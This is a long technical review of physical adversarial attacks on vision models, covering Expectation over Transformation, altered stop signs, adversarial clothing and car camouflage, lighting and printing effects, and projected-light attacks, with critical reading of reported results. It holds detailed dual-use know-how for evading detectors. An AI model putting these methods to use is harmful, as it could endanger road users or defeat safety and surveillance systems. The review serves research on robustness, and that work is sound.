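$$\min_{p} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[L\left(F(t(p)),\, y^{*}\right)\right]$$

T is a collection of transformations, such as rotations and changes of size, and t is one drawn from it at random. The loss L falls as the model F moves towards the wrong label y*. At each step of the search, software draws several transformations, applies each one to the current pattern and runs the model on the results. It then traces the gradients back through the transformations to the pattern, averages them and adjusts the pattern slightly. Averaging favours details that help in most views over those that help at only one distance.

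A good average can still hide failures at some angles within the chosen range and, as with any universal perturbation, guarantees nothing outside it.

Athalye and colleagues also applied the method to solid objects by treating the computer rendering of a 3D model as one of the transformations. The best-known result is a 3D-printed turtle with an altered surface, which a classifier labelled as a rifle from most angles, according to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019). The turtle disproved any general claim that changing the viewpoint destroys an attack. However, it was a small object in front of a classifier, whereas Lu's group was concerned with detectors in moving cars.

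Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, came closer to that setting with real, full-sized stop signs. They argued that purely synthetic transformations could miss physical effects, so they averaged over photographs of signs taken at different distances, angles and light levels, as well as over synthetic variations. The central term of their objective is:

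$$\mathbb{E}_{x_i \sim X^V}\; J\left(f_\theta\left(x_i + T_i(M_x \cdot \delta)\right),\, y^{*}\right)$$

Each $x_i$ is an image of the sign from the collection $X^V$. The mask $M_x$ confines the perturbation δ to chosen parts of the sign, and $T_i$ moves and rotates the perturbation with the sign. J is the loss. Further terms penalise large perturbations and colours that a printer cannot reproduce.

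The researchers first photographed the altered signs from fixed positions. They then drove towards the signs from about 76 m away at up to 32 km/h, filming from the car with a smartphone. They tested the photographs and every tenth video frame on LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN, two small sign classifiers they had trained themselves. An attack counted as a success only if the classifier classified the sign as the speed limit the researchers had chosen.

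| Altered stop sign | Classifier | Fixed positions | Moving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster over the whole sign | LISA-CNN | 100% | 100% |
| Black and white stickers | LISA-CNN | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stickers | GTSRB-CNN | 80% | 87.5% |

LISA-CNN recognised the unaltered stop sign in every test, so ordinary mistakes do not inflate the attacks' success rates. Some other designs were less effective. Stickers that imitated graffiti succeeded in 66.7% of the photographs from fixed positions. A faint pattern on the arrow of a right-turn sign caused the intended misclassification in 11 of 15 combinations of distance and angle, and a different one in the other four.

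Eykholt and colleagues made the attacker's task easier by cropping each image by hand so that the sign was framed as it had been when they computed the perturbation. When they used a partly random crop that still contained most of the sign, the attack produced the intended wrong label in 70% of cases for LISA-CNN and 60% for GTSRB-CNN. LISA-CNN gave some wrong label in 90% of cases and GTSRB-CNN in 100%, so careful framing mattered more for causing a particular error than for causing any error at all.

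The next disagreement was about detection, because a car's software has to find a sign before it can read it. In October, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) replied in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* that the signs made by Evtimov and colleagues did not fool standard detectors. A detector chooses its own box around an object, and the box is rarely exact, so the pattern reaches the classification stage with a slightly different position and size each time, a bit like a random crop.

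Members of the same group overturned the broader conclusion two months later. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) created patterns that fooled two standard detectors, Faster R-CNN and YOLO. The patterns generalised well across digital image sequences. Some physical versions also worked, but they required large perturbations.

*Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) reports that YOLO, tested outdoors, missed or misread a sign covered by a printed poster in 72.5% of video frames and one with printed stickers in 63.5%. The poster also fooled a second model, Faster R-CNN, in 85.9% of frames in a laboratory but only 40.2% outdoors. Transfer between models alone can't explain this drop, because Faster R-CNN was used in both places. Going outdoors changed several conditions at once, so the drop can't be attributed specifically to distance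 or angle.

The original objection was correct about patterns computed from one view, but it did not hold for attacks in general. Averaging over many views was enough to produce patterns that worked from a moving car.

### Curved, folding and partly hidden surfaces

A homography describes every view of a road sign because the sign is flat and rigid, but a shirt curves around the body and changes shape. Suppose a 30 cm wide pattern wraps around a roughly cylindrical torso with a radius of 15 cm. From the front, the middle of the pattern faces the camera, while its left and right edges face 57 degrees away and appear about half their true width. If the person turns by 45 degrees, one edge moves to 12 degrees and the other to 102 degrees, out of sight. Stretching or tilting a flat picture cannot reproduce this, because each vertical strip is foreshortened by a different amount and some strips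 disappear. Folds and swinging arms add further changes that a homography's eight parameters cannot describe.

An intermediate solution is to bend the flat picture. The adversarial T-shirt of Xu and colleagues (2020) used thin-plate splines to imitate creased fabric, according to *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (Yan, Hu and colleagues, 2026). A thin-plate spline moves a set of control points to new positions and smoothly bends everything between them. It handles wrinkles better than a homography, but it has no depth, so it can't show which part of the shirt an arm would hide. *AdvSerial* (Huang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) argues that such two-dimensional methods often fail when the viewpoint or posture changes.

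More recent attacks optimise the pattern on a 3D model. Software unwraps the model's surface into a flat picture, much as a tailor lays out the pieces of a jacket, and records which point of the picture belongs to which point of the surface. This correspondence is called a UV map. A renderer then produces the view from a given camera:

$$I_{adv} = R(M,\, T_{adv};\, \theta_c)$$

Here $M$ is the object's shape, $T_{adv}$ is the flat texture, and $\theta_c$ is the camera's position and settings. The renderer accounts for foreshortening, curvature and hidden parts. If it is differentiable, the attacker can backpropagate from the model's output through the rendered image to the texture, so the method is still Expectation over Transformation, but with a more accurate description of each view.

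The result depends on how closely the 3D model resembles the real object, and a body is harder to model than a car. UV-Attack (Yan et al., 2025) addresses this with a dynamic neural radiance field, a network that learns from photographs to render a moving scene from new viewpoints. The attacker can therefore optimise the clothing texture on a moving person rather than a stiff mannequin.

Huang and colleagues use an animated mesh of a clothed person for their attack, also called AdvSerial. They optimise one texture on ordinary photographs, on single rendered views with random poses and on short rendered sequences. A special loss discourages the detector from finding the person again after it has lost them:

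$$\mathcal{L}_{serial} = 1 - \frac{\sum_t w_t \hat{S}_t}{\sum_t w_t}$$

$\hat{S}_t$ is close to 1 when the detector misses the person in frame t and close to 0 when it finds them. The weight $w_t$ grows with the number of misses immediately before that frame, so a detection that interrupts a long run of misses is penalised more heavily than an isolated one.

The researchers tested the effect of posture by filming people in printed clothes and measuring how often a detector found them. One of the prints was AdvTexture, an earlier design that also covers the whole garment.

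| Movement | Ordinary clothes | AdvTexture | AdvSerial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 100% | 8.4% | 8.7% |
| Turning | 100% | 21.7% | 17.6% |
| Running | 100% | 48.9% | 15.8% |
| Swinging arms | 100% | 61.3% | 29.3% |
| Walking | 100% | 53.3% | 35.6% |

The two textures were equally effective on someone standing still, but AdvTexture lost much more of its effect when the person moved, as one would expect if animation during optimisation helped. But the comparison isn't entirely even, because the new texture was made for the detector YOLOv5n, whereas Huang and colleagues say they used the published versions of rival patterns, whose common target was YOLOv2. AdvTexture may therefore have done worse partly because it transferred poorly between detectors.

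A separate experiment estimated the effect of animated poses more directly. Adding them to a simpler version of AdvSerial raised the attack success rate from 82.8% to 84.3%, while adding only the special loss raised it to 85.4%. Adding both, along with a method for smoothing the seams between repeated tiles, raised it to 89.9%. The simpler version therefore accounted for most of the success. Even the full attack was weakest against walking, which is what pedestrians mostly do. Huang and colleagues attribute this to moving limbs, which hide parts of the texture and expose the outline of the body.

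Cars are rigid, so a single accurate mesh can represent one from every side. *PhyCamo* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) optimises a texture for a whole vehicle. It varies the apparent distance by shrinking a background picture and using an image-generating model to fill in the missing surroundings. Its objective also pushes a network's internal features for the camouflaged car away from those for the normal car and towards those for the same scene without a car.

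In simulation, an adversarial texture hid a car from the detector YOLOv3 in 96.7% of cases, compared with 6.7% for an unaltered car. The rate fell to 75.2% in a physical test, which used a 1:64 model of an Audi, about 7 cm long, wrapped in the texture. Six rival textures scored between 37.3% and 52.5% on the same model car. The physical results don't include how often the detector missed the unaltered model, so they don't show how much the texture improved on that baseline, but the textures can still be compared with each other. A small model reproduces the angles of a full-sized car well, but is much less faithful in paint, reflections and the blur of a distant lens.

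### When near and far views conflict

Zhang, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their camouflage fails when its texture blurs as the camera moves away. Adding distant views to the average may not fix this, because near and far views can require different changes to the same texture.

Suppose the 20 cm patch from the earlier example is stored as a grid of 100 by 100 coloured squares. Seen head-on from 2 m, each square covers about one pixel, so every square receives its own gradient. At 10 m and 60 degrees, all 10,000 squares together cover only 200 pixels. If the renderer reads one square per pixel, at least 9,800 squares receive no gradient from that view. If it averages, about 50 neighbouring squares share each pixel and receive the same gradient, even where the attack requires them to have different colours in the near view.

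The near and far views produce gradients $g_{near}$ and $g_{far}$ for the same texture. Like gradients from different clips, they conflict when they point more than 90 degrees apart ($g_{near} \cdot g_{far} < 0$). The larger gradient dominates an ordinary average, so the attacker may end up with a texture that works well at close range and poorly at long range, even while the average loss continues to improve.

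Huang and colleagues describe two recent methods that adjust the gradients before combining them. Liang and colleagues (2025) calibrate gradients to correct for the uneven sampling of a texture at different distances, and a related method, GRAC (2025), reweights them to reduce conflicts between viewing angles. Neither method can restore detail that the camera fails to record, so a pattern meant to work at long range still needs large shapes.

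Bagley and colleagues build large shapes into the pattern from the start. Their software divides the patch into superpixels, irregular blocks of a single colour, and adjusts their borders and colours throughout the search. When the image shrinks, most pixels inside a block mix only with others of the same colour. Patches with fewer than about 1,000 blocks were ineffective, and allowing more than that brought no further improvement.

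The researchers measured the effect in pictures of pedestrians with average precision, a score that reflects both missed people and false alarms. They set the score to 100% for pictures without a patch, so a lower score means a stronger attack. A patch of random noise left the score at 92.2%, a well-known earlier patch lowered it to 25.0%, and the better superpixel patch lowered it to 16.3%. Dividing a finished patch into blocks gave a score of 30.6%, a weaker attack than the earlier patch, so coarse shapes helped only when the search for the patch took them into account.

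### Recent tests by distance and angle

The distances in physical tests vary so much that two success rates may have almost nothing in common.

| Test | What carried the pattern | Camera distance | Viewing angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | Road sign | From about 76 m until the car passed | Approach on a straight road |
| Bagley and colleagues | Screen on a cardboard figure | 2–9 m | Up to 45° sideways and 20° vertically |
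| Yan and colleagues | 24 cm patch on a person | 0.5–1.5 m | 0° and 30° to either side |
| Huang and colleagues | Printed clothes | 5–30 m, and 3 m for the full circle | About 9.5–45° from above, and a full circle |

Yan and colleagues ran 20 trials at each of nine combinations of distance and angle. They report that their patch worked best head-on and at 1 to 1.5 m, with acceptable results at 30 degrees. They call 1.5 m far range for surveillance, but few security cameras are that close to the people they film. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, their patch would be 160 pixels wide at 1.5 m and 24 at 10 m. The test therefore leaves out the distances where loss of detail becomes a serious problem.

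Bagley and colleagues put the superpixel patches through a harder test. They showed each patch on a screen attached to life-sized cardboard figures of celebrities, in a laboratory with controlled lighting. The screen let them change patterns without moving anything else, and they also tested a black screen and random noise. As the distance from the camera increases from 2 m to 9 m, the patch's area in the image shrinks by a factor of about 20.

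The new patches beat the earlier design at most distances and angles, but the effect of every optimised patch tended to weaken as the camera moved back. The detector's confidence also fell for figures with no patch or a random one, which limits the possible gain from an optimised patch at long range. The decline was irregular, with sharp jumps between neighbouring distances, so success at 4 m and 8 m does not guarantee success at 6 m. Sideways views generally weakened the attack, although some patches still worked at extreme angles.

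Cardboard figures also do not move. When the researchers tested the patches on real people who turned, shifted position and moved their limbs, the patches failed to prevent detection in most cases with rotation or sideways movement. The screen emits its own light, so these results are weak evidence of how a printed copy would perform under the same lamps.

Huang and colleagues test at the longest range of the three recent studies, with a surveillance camera mounted 3 m high indoors and 5 m high outdoors. The camera's resolution and field of view imply a focal length of about 1,000 pixels, as in the earlier example. At 30 m, a person 1.7 m tall is about 57 pixels high in the recording, and a 20 cm patch would be less than 7 pixels wide. Their texture covers about 85% of the body, a much larger area than such a patch.

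In good light, the detectors reliably found people in ordinary clothes across their effective ranges. With the printed clothes, the confidence scores of YOLOv2 and YOLOv3 mostly fell below the threshold for reporting a person, and YOLOv5 found the person only occasionally. Faster R-CNN and D-DETR, which have different designs, still worked fairly well at close range but got worse at medium and long range. The attack therefore became more effective against these two with distance, the opposite of the trend for superpixel patches. A likely reason is that a whole-body texture leaves few other clues, and images taken from far away contain little detail for recognising a head or an arm. The paper's discussion also claims high effectiveness up to 40 m, but the filmed distance test stops at 30 m.

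High cameras make the attack harder because the head and shoulders hide the chest. In a simulation, Huang and colleagues moved a virtual camera in an arc from in front of a person, over their head and down behind them. The attack succeeded in nearly all frames up to 60 degrees but in only 57.3% between 80 and 90 degrees. Two rival patterns, whose more uniform textures remained visible on the shoulders, stayed above about 75% in that range. Just past the vertical, the attack's success rose again to at least 95%. Foreshortening is almost the same on either side of the vertical, so something else must help explain the rise, such as the shape of the body or the part of the texture on the back.

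Success rates were much lower in a different simulator. With the camera fixed at 60 degrees, 8 to 12 m away and at eight positions around the person, textures made for five detectors succeeded in 29% to 46% of sunny scenes. This is still substantially higher than the 5.6% for ordinary clothes, but far below the near-perfect result in the simulator that resembled the one used to make the texture.

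The filmed tests also contradict the simulated results for views from behind. In tests filmed from all sides at a distance of 3 m, the attack's success rate against YOLOv2 and YOLOv3 was high from most directions but almost zero from a few angles behind the person. Against YOLOv5, it was above 80% from the front and sides and lower from some angles behind. Across 525 real images of people in the clothes made for YOLOv5, the detector missed about three-quarters, but this average doesn't show how the results varied with the side of the person in view. No filmed test used a nearly vertical view, so the evidence for the steepest views comes entirely from simulation.

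## Changes of lighting and camera exposure

The colours of a printed pattern in a video depend on the light, the camera's settings and the printer, while the viewpoint determines the pattern's position and shape in the frame. A camera can largely correct a uniform change in brightness, but not a shadow, a reflection or the noise in a very dark scene. Attacks made with light are more fragile than printed ones because other light in the scene dilutes them.

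### From the lamp to the pixel

When light falls on a surface, the surface reflects a share of it, called the reflectance. The camera's sensor measures the reflected light through red, green and blue filters, and software turns the measurements into pixel values. A simple model for one colour channel c is:

$$I_c = \Big[\text{clip}\big(g\,w_c\,(k\,E_c\,\rho_c + n_c)\big)\Big]^{1/\gamma}$$

Here $E_c$ is the incoming light, $\rho_c$ is the reflectance and $n_c$ is noise. The exposure k grows with the shutter time and the size of the lens opening, while the gain g amplifies the signal electronically. The white-balance factor $w_c$ corrects for the colour of the lamp. The clip function limits values to the range 0 to 1, and the exponent brightens dark tones, with γ usually around 2.2. Compression then discards fine detail and weak contrast before the model receives the frame.

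A digital perturbation bypasses all these steps, but a printed pattern enters the formula at the start, as a set of reflectances that are multiplied by the light. Under one unit of light, the light reflected by two inks with reflectances of 0.6 and 0.3 differs by 0.3. Under one fifth of that light, it differs by only 0.06. The exponent reduces this loss, so on the usual scale of 0 to 255, the gap between the stored values shrinks from about 55 levels to 26.

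### What the camera can restore

Automatic exposure responds to a dim lamp by collecting more light or amplifying the signal. If the camera raises its exposure fivefold, the two inks return to 0.6 and 0.3. A single factor restores both values because their ratio is two to one however bright the lamp is. White balance corrects colour in a similar way. If a yellowish lamp delivers only 40% as much blue as red, multiplying the blue channel by 2.5 compensates. But the camera has to estimate the lamp's colour from the picture, and a large, colourful pattern can distort the estimate.

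Noise limits this recovery. The number of photons reaching a pixel fluctuates by roughly its square root. Suppose the brighter ink sends 6,000 photons to a pixel and the darker one 3,000. The gap between them is about 32 times its typical fluctuation. At one fifth of the light the ratio falls to 14, and at one hundredth to three. Gain doesn't help, because it amplifies the signal and the noise together. A longer shutter time collects more photons but blurs anything that moves. The sensor's electronics add further noise, which matters most in the dark. *A Physically-Grounded Attack and Adaptive Defense Framework for Real-World Low-Light Image Enhancement* (2026) imitates dark photographs by adding both kinds of noise to the raw sensor values, before the camera's processing.

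Clipping destroys information at the bright end of the scale. When a well-lit poster hangs in front of a dark wall, the camera may quadruple its exposure to brighten the wall. This would push the poster's two inks from 0.6 and 0.3 to 2.4 and 1.2. Both exceed the maximum of 1, so both turn white, and no later processing of the frame can recover the pattern.

A video camera also takes time to adjust. In *SLAP*, a study of patterns cast by a projector, Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues (2020) recorded a surface while its colour suddenly changed, and the pixel values took several frames to settle. When a car enters a tunnel, its camera may therefore record a roadside pattern as too dark for a moment before recording it correctly. A model that combines frames then receives both versions in one clip.

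### Shadows, gloss and fog

A single exposure factor works only if the light changes equally everywhere. When a shadow falls across half of a pattern and cuts the light there to one fifth, the ink with a reflectance of 0.6 produces a brightness of 0.6 in the sun and 0.12 in the shadow. This contrast of 0.48 is larger than the 0.3 between the two inks, and the edge of the shadow adds a shape that the attacker did not design.

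A glossy surface reflects some of the lamp's light like a mirror, without colouring it, so the reflection adds to the brightness of the pattern instead of multiplying it. If the reflection adds 0.5 to both inks, they rise from 0.6 and 0.3 to 1.1 and 0.8, and clipping at 1 reduces the difference between them from 0.3 to 0.2. The position of the reflection depends on both the lamp and the camera, so a glossy pattern can lose different parts from different camera angles.

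Fog replaces part of the light from the surface with light scattered by the air. If half the light gets through and the fog has a brightness of 0.8, the inks become 0.7 and 0.55. Their difference halves and their ratio falls from 2 to about 1.3, so changing the exposure cannot restore both values.

Testing under one fixed lamp leaves out most of these effects. Bagley and colleagues, who took their measurements in a laboratory with controlled lighting, acknowledge that even their best patches remain sensitive to lighting.

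### Errors in printing

The pattern may already have the wrong colours before any light falls on it. Wei and colleagues describe a common precaution, the non-printability score:

$$\mathcal{L}_{nps} = \sum_{p \in \text{patch}} \min_{c \in C} \|p - c\|^2$$

The score sums the squared distance from each pixel p of the patch to the nearest colour in C, a list of colours that a printer can produce. Minimising the score together with the attack's loss steers the search towards printable colours.

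The list of printable colours is usually generic. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) printed and scanned a chart of 216 squares to measure the colours their own printer could produce. They then designed decals for vehicle roofs seen from the air, restricting some to the measured colours and others to an evenly spaced set of digital colours, with all other recorded settings the same. They compared each decal with a control of the same size.

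Restricting the attack to the measured colours made it stronger against three of six conventional segmentation models, which label every pixel of an image, but weaker against two of four detectors and a segmentation model that takes its categories from a text prompt. The number of colours and their saturation did not explain the result. When Shrestha and colleagues matched sets of colours in number, lightness and saturation but changed the hues, the net success rate ranged from 3.5% to 13.6%. The loss in printing therefore depends on which colours the printer produces.

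The test with printed decals detected no effect on the models, but it was too small to rule one out. It put an upper limit of 13.3% on the success rate, and the simulation had predicted 12.1%, so the data are compatible both with complete failure of the attack and with full agreement between simulation and reality.

*Brightness-Restricted Adversarial Attack Patch* (2023) simulated printing errors by adding random noise to a patch's colours in proportion to their values. With errors of up to 20%, the success rate of an ordinary patch fell only from 89.4% to 83.3%. The success rate of a patch limited to about a quarter of full brightness fell from 74.2% to 27.3%, even though its darker colours received smaller errors in absolute terms. The ordinary patch seems to tolerate errors better because it has more contrast than it needs. Real printers also shift whole ranges of colour in the same direction,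 which random noise doesn't reproduce.

*TRAP* (2026), an attack on models that control robots, measures colour shifts with a printed board of reference colours. It trains a small network on a photograph of the board to predict how each digital colour will appear on camera. This correction made the simulated patches look more like the real ones. But the photograph combines the printer's errors with the effects of the camera and the lamp, so the correction may be wrong under a different lamp.

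### A scene with adjustable light

Attackers often prepare for new lighting by randomly brightening and darkening images during Expectation over Transformation. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) does this to imitate slight over- and underexposure, and keeps the transformations modest because very complex ones make a working pattern hard to find. But changing the brightness of a finished image does not reproduce how highlights and shadows shift when the sun moves.

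*R-PGA* (Lou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) simulates the lighting. It reconstructs a car from photographs using 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents an object as many small, partly transparent blobs. In the standard version, a blob's colour can vary with the viewing direction. This reproduces highlights well, but it also means the attack's search can give the same spot on the car one colour for a camera on the left and another for a camera on the right, which no paint can do.

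R-PGA separates the material from the light. Each blob receives a base colour, or albedo, along with a roughness, a metallic quality and a surface direction n. The renderer then works out how much light $L_o$ leaves the surface towards the camera:

$$L_o(\omega_o) = \int_{\Omega} f_r(\omega_i, \omega_o)\, L_i(\omega_i)\, (\omega_i \cdot n)\, d\omega_i$$

The integral adds up the light $L_i$ that arrives from every direction $\omega_i$ above the surface. The factor $f_r$, which depends on the material, gives the share that the surface reflects towards the camera, and the dot product reduces the contribution of light that strikes at a shallow angle. To change the lighting, the software replaces the environment map, a panoramic image of the incoming light. The search alters only the albedo, so the same paint has to work in all views and lighting conditions.

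Relighting only the car would put a car lit for dusk on a midday street. When Lou and colleagues tried to separate material from light in the whole scene, the reconstruction failed because the photographs showed the scene's outer parts from too few sides. They therefore use an image-generating model, which takes the original picture, the new environment map and the relit car, and produces a matching background. They trained this model on pairs of images from CARLA, a driving simulator, which showed 18 types of vehicle in five kinds of weather and light, none of them fog.

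### Average and worst conditions

The last part of R-PGA changes how the search treats the conditions. Suppose one camouflage succeeds in every image under nine of ten lighting conditions but always fails at dusk, while another succeeds in 80% of images under all ten. The first has the better average, 90% against 80%, and an ordinary search would choose it. Anyone interested in whether the attack works at dusk would reach the opposite conclusion. The two objectives are:

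$$\text{average: } \min_{a}\ \mathbb{E}_{c}\left[L(a,c)\right] \qquad\qquad \text{worst case: } \min_{a}\ \max_{c}\ L(a,c)$$

Here a is the albedo, c is a combination of lighting, distance and camera angle, and L is high when the attack fails.

Lou and colleagues found that three earlier camouflages, all optimised for average performance, failed over similar ranges of camera angles. They attribute this to the car's shape and to parts, such as windows, that carry no camouflage. During ordinary optimisation, the easy views dominate the early steps, and the texture converges before it becomes effective from the hard ones.

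Finding the worst condition at every step would take too long. R-PGA instead divides the conditions into groups and keeps a difficulty score $s_i$ for each, a running average of its recent losses. It picks the next condition with probability

$$P(c_i) = \frac{\exp(s_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j/\tau)}$$

All the scores start high, so the search first visits every group and then returns more often to those where the attack keeps failing. The setting τ controls how strongly the search is weighted towards those groups.

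The researchers prove that sampling in this way minimises a smooth substitute for the worst loss, which exceeds the worst loss by at most τ log M for M groups. The proof assumes that the scores equal the current losses, but the algorithm uses running averages. The guarantee may also be loose. With 100 groups and τ = 1, as in their experiments, the bound on the excess is 4.6, while the detector's confidence in a single image cannot exceed 1. If the scores are confidences for single images, the search would sample the hardest condition at most 2.7 times as often as the easiest, which is closer to averaging over conditions than to targeting the worst case. Scores summed over several images could produce a much stronger preference for hard conditions.

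### Results in simulation and on a model car

The simulated test covered six kinds of weather and light, including fog and darkness, four distances from 5 to 20 m, ten camera heights from level to directly overhead, and 18 directions around the car, for a total of 4,320 images per camouflage. Lou and colleagues measured average precision on a scale from 0 to 1, where a lower score means a stronger attack. For YOLOv3, the detector they used to make the texture, the score fell from 0.525 for the plain car to 0.023. The average across six detectors fell from 0.613 to 0.068, compared with 0.133 for the best competing camouflage.

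PGA, the same group's earlier method without relighting, had already lowered the score for YOLOv3, the known detector, to 0.032, and the new method lowered it by less than 0.01 more. The new method's advantage came largely from transfer to the other five detectors. Two larger detection models, DINO and GLIP, still did fairly well, with scores falling from 0.90 to 0.74 and from 0.94 to 0.67.

Removing one component at a time gives some idea of what relighting contributes. YOLOv3 scored 0.023 against the full attack and 0.082 without relighting. It scored 0.068 without the generated backgrounds and 0.065 without the preference for difficult conditions. All three reduced versions were less effective than the older PGA, which scored 0.032, so the components seem to depend on one another on this detector.

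The researchers also plot results separately by weather, distance, camera height and direction, and conclude that R-PGA is the most consistent method. But each plot averages over other conditions. Even the plot of failures by height and direction combines all the weather and distances. A camouflage that failed only in fog at 20 m could still look good in every plot, so the plots are weak evidence for a claim about worst cases.

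For the physical test, the researchers put printed stickers on a 1:24 model of an Audi and took about 1,200 images of each camouflage in strong, normal and low light. They tested only YOLOv3.

| Camouflage on the model car | Strong light | Normal light | Low light | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.909 | 0.913 | 0.917 | 0.913 |
| DTA | 0.787 | 0.804 | 0.907 | 0.833 |
| GRAC | 0.614 | 0.450 | 0.816 | 0.627 |
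| GCAC | 0.635 | 0.235 | 0.815 | 0.562 |
| RAUCA-E2E | 0.361 | 0.221 | 0.453 | 0.345 |
| ACTIVE | 0.347 | 0.243 | 0.396 | 0.328 |
| R-PGA | 0.303 | 0.185 | 0.364 | 0.284 |

The detector found the plain car equally well in all three lights, so the differences in the other rows come from the camouflage. GCAC, the method by Liang and colleagues that calibrates gradients between distances, was among the best in normal light but almost useless in low light. A test in only one light would have missed this difference. Every camouflage was least effective in low light, and all except DTA also worked less well in strong light than in normal light. Noise and glare would produce this pattern, but the experiment doesn't separate the two, and Lou and colleagues don't report the light levels or the camera's exposure settings.

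R-PGA was the most effective attack under each lighting condition. The R-PGA paper reports a lead of 0.061 over RAUCA-E2E, named there as the strongest competitor. However, ACTIVE has a better average in the same results, so the lead over the strongest competitor is 0.044.

The physical test covers a much smaller range of conditions than the simulation. The camera stood 20 to 50 cm from the model car, equivalent to about 5 to 12 m for a real car, so the test has no equivalent of the simulated views at 15 and 20 m. It filmed from two elevation angles, 30 and 60 degrees, instead of ten. The test used three levels of brightness instead of six kinds of weather, and did not include fog. The physical scores are averages over all distances and angles, so we can't tell from them which views caused the failures. They are good evidence that the camouflage works under several indoor lights, but only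 weak evidence of how it would perform on a full-sized car in fog.

### Attacks made of light

An attacker can also use light as the perturbation. *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (2026) lists earlier attacks that used projectors, laser beams, shadows and reflected light, and notes that studies of how lighting affects vision-language models have mostly been digital. For robots, *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (2026) searches for the most harmful spotlight settings.

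A lamp adds its light to whatever is already in the room, and the surface reflects the sum:

$$\text{reflected light} = \rho\,(E_{room} + E_{lamp}) \qquad\qquad \text{lamp's share} = \frac{E_{lamp}}{E_{room} + E_{lamp}}$$

If a lamp adds 50 lux (the unit for light arriving on a surface) to a room with 100 lux of other light, it supplies 33% of the total. In a room with 1,000 lux of other light, it supplies less than 5%. Automatic exposure cannot correct this because it scales the lamp's light and the other light equally. A printed pattern, by contrast, keeps its two-to-one brightness ratio in both rooms.

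If the exposure stays fixed, switching the lamp on raises a grey surface's stored pixel value from 0.50 to about 0.60 in the darker room but only 0.51 in the brighter one. The universal flicker in the digital tests had an average offset of 15.5% of the pixel range.

The formula also explains why a real lamp doesn't produce the uniform offset of a digital flicker. A white shirt reflects far more of the added light than a black one, and a wall close to the lamp receives more of it than a distant wall. *SwitchPatch* (2025), which combines printed patches with coloured light, likewise notes that the light is more visible at night than in strong sunlight. A shadow instead removes a fraction of the existing light, so it can be strong on a sunny day, when a lamp would be too weak. However, it needs a directional light source and fades under an overcast sky.

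### The flickering bulb in a real room

Pony and colleagues tested their flicker with a colour-changing bulb in a room where a person performed actions in front of a camera. The digital perturbation both raises and lowers pixel values, but a bulb can only add light, so they ran the bulb at about half its maximum brightness to let it vary in both directions. They also corrected for the camera's response to the bulb's colours and chose a smoother sequence because the bulb needs time to change.

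In one version of the test, a flicker was computed from a recording of the scene without an attack, then played in a similar scene with the person in a different position and different clothes. In the example given, the model I3D recognised "ironing" before the flicker began and changed to "drawing" after a delay. The model uses the latest 90 frames, or 3.6 seconds at the camera's 25 frames per second, so the attacked frames take that long to fill the whole clip. When the flicker stopped, the correct label returned after a similar delay.

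The other version used a universal flicker, which was strong enough for people in the room to notice. In the researchers' example of the setup, the model misclassified "juggling balls" as "skydiving".

These demonstrations establish that a real lamp can cause such errors, since the model classifies the scene correctly before and after, but they give little indication of how often this happens. Pony and colleagues do not report the number of attempts, success rate or light level for the physical test, and they describe no trial with brighter room lighting. They compared their flicker with a random one in digital tests, but not in the physical test with the bulb. The delay that Lovisotto and colleagues observed in their camera could also hinder the attack, because a sensor that needs several frames to settle would smooth out rapid changes.

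### Projected patterns

A projector can cast different colours on different parts of an object. Lovisotto and colleagues aimed one at stop signs, but brighter ambient light reduces the projector's share of the light on a sign. By their figures, a 2,000-lumen office projector can deliver about 2,000 lux to one square metre. That would be 80% of the light on the sign in an office with 500 lux, but only 10% outdoors on a sunny day with about 18,000 lux.

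The surface also limits the attacker to a smaller range of colours than printed stickers allow. Red paint reflects little blue or green light, so most projections on a stop sign look reddish. The researchers measured this range by filming the sign under 27 projected colours. They took the median of ten frames for each colour to reduce noise, then trained a small network to predict the colour in the camera from the colours of the surface and the projection. The attack could then use the network's gradients. But the measurements depend on the ambient light and the camera's exposure at the time, so a change in either can make the predictions wrong.

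In *SLAP*, a projected pattern hid a sign from detectors in up to 99% of camera frames at various angles and distances when the surroundings were not bright. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) gives a success rate of more than 77% for *SLAP*'s test from a moving car on a private road. The detectors, YOLOv3 and Mask R-CNN, are now old. Even at the time, training a model on examples of the attack prevented most of its effect, with some loss of accuracy on ordinary images. Newer models don't remove the attack's dependence on ambient light, because the light affects the image before any model receives it.

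Later work aimed for projections that are harder to see and work from more angles. For *VIPA*, Han, Deng and Huang (2026) photographed each of five scenes from 18 positions under several projected patterns. They used these pictures to build a model with Gaussian splatting, much as R-PGA does, but with separate terms for the projector's light and the light of the room. They then searched for one faint projection that worked on average from all 18 positions and against three image classifiers.

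The researchers tested the attack with real photographs from 20 new positions for each scene. The classifiers gave a label other than the object's usual one in 74.9% of cases, compared with 58.3% and 56.9% for two earlier methods. In 32.0% of cases, they gave the specific wrong label the researchers had chosen. The results do not include the classifiers' error rate from these positions without the attack, so it is unknown how much the attack increased it.

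In three other scenes, using 18 viewpoints in the search instead of one raised the success rate from 50.7% to 90.9%. The main test also used 18 viewpoints but had a success rate of 74.9%, which suggests that the choice of scene matters a lot. Dark objects such as a basketball were particularly difficult because they absorb most of the projected light.

All the new camera positions had to be in front of the object because the projector lit only that side. In the one scene for which the researchers list every position, the camera was between 63 and 75 cm from the object, up to 57 degrees to the left and 47 degrees to the right, and up to 18 degrees above and 2 degrees below the horizontal. The object also had to stay still because even a slight movement misaligned the projection.

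The test varied the camera's position but not the room lighting. Han and colleagues include ambient light in their model, but they estimate it from photographs taken in the same setup. Their projections change the image's colours only slightly so that people won't notice them, which leaves little margin for the contrast lost when daylight enters the room.

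## Measuring where a fixed patch works and fails

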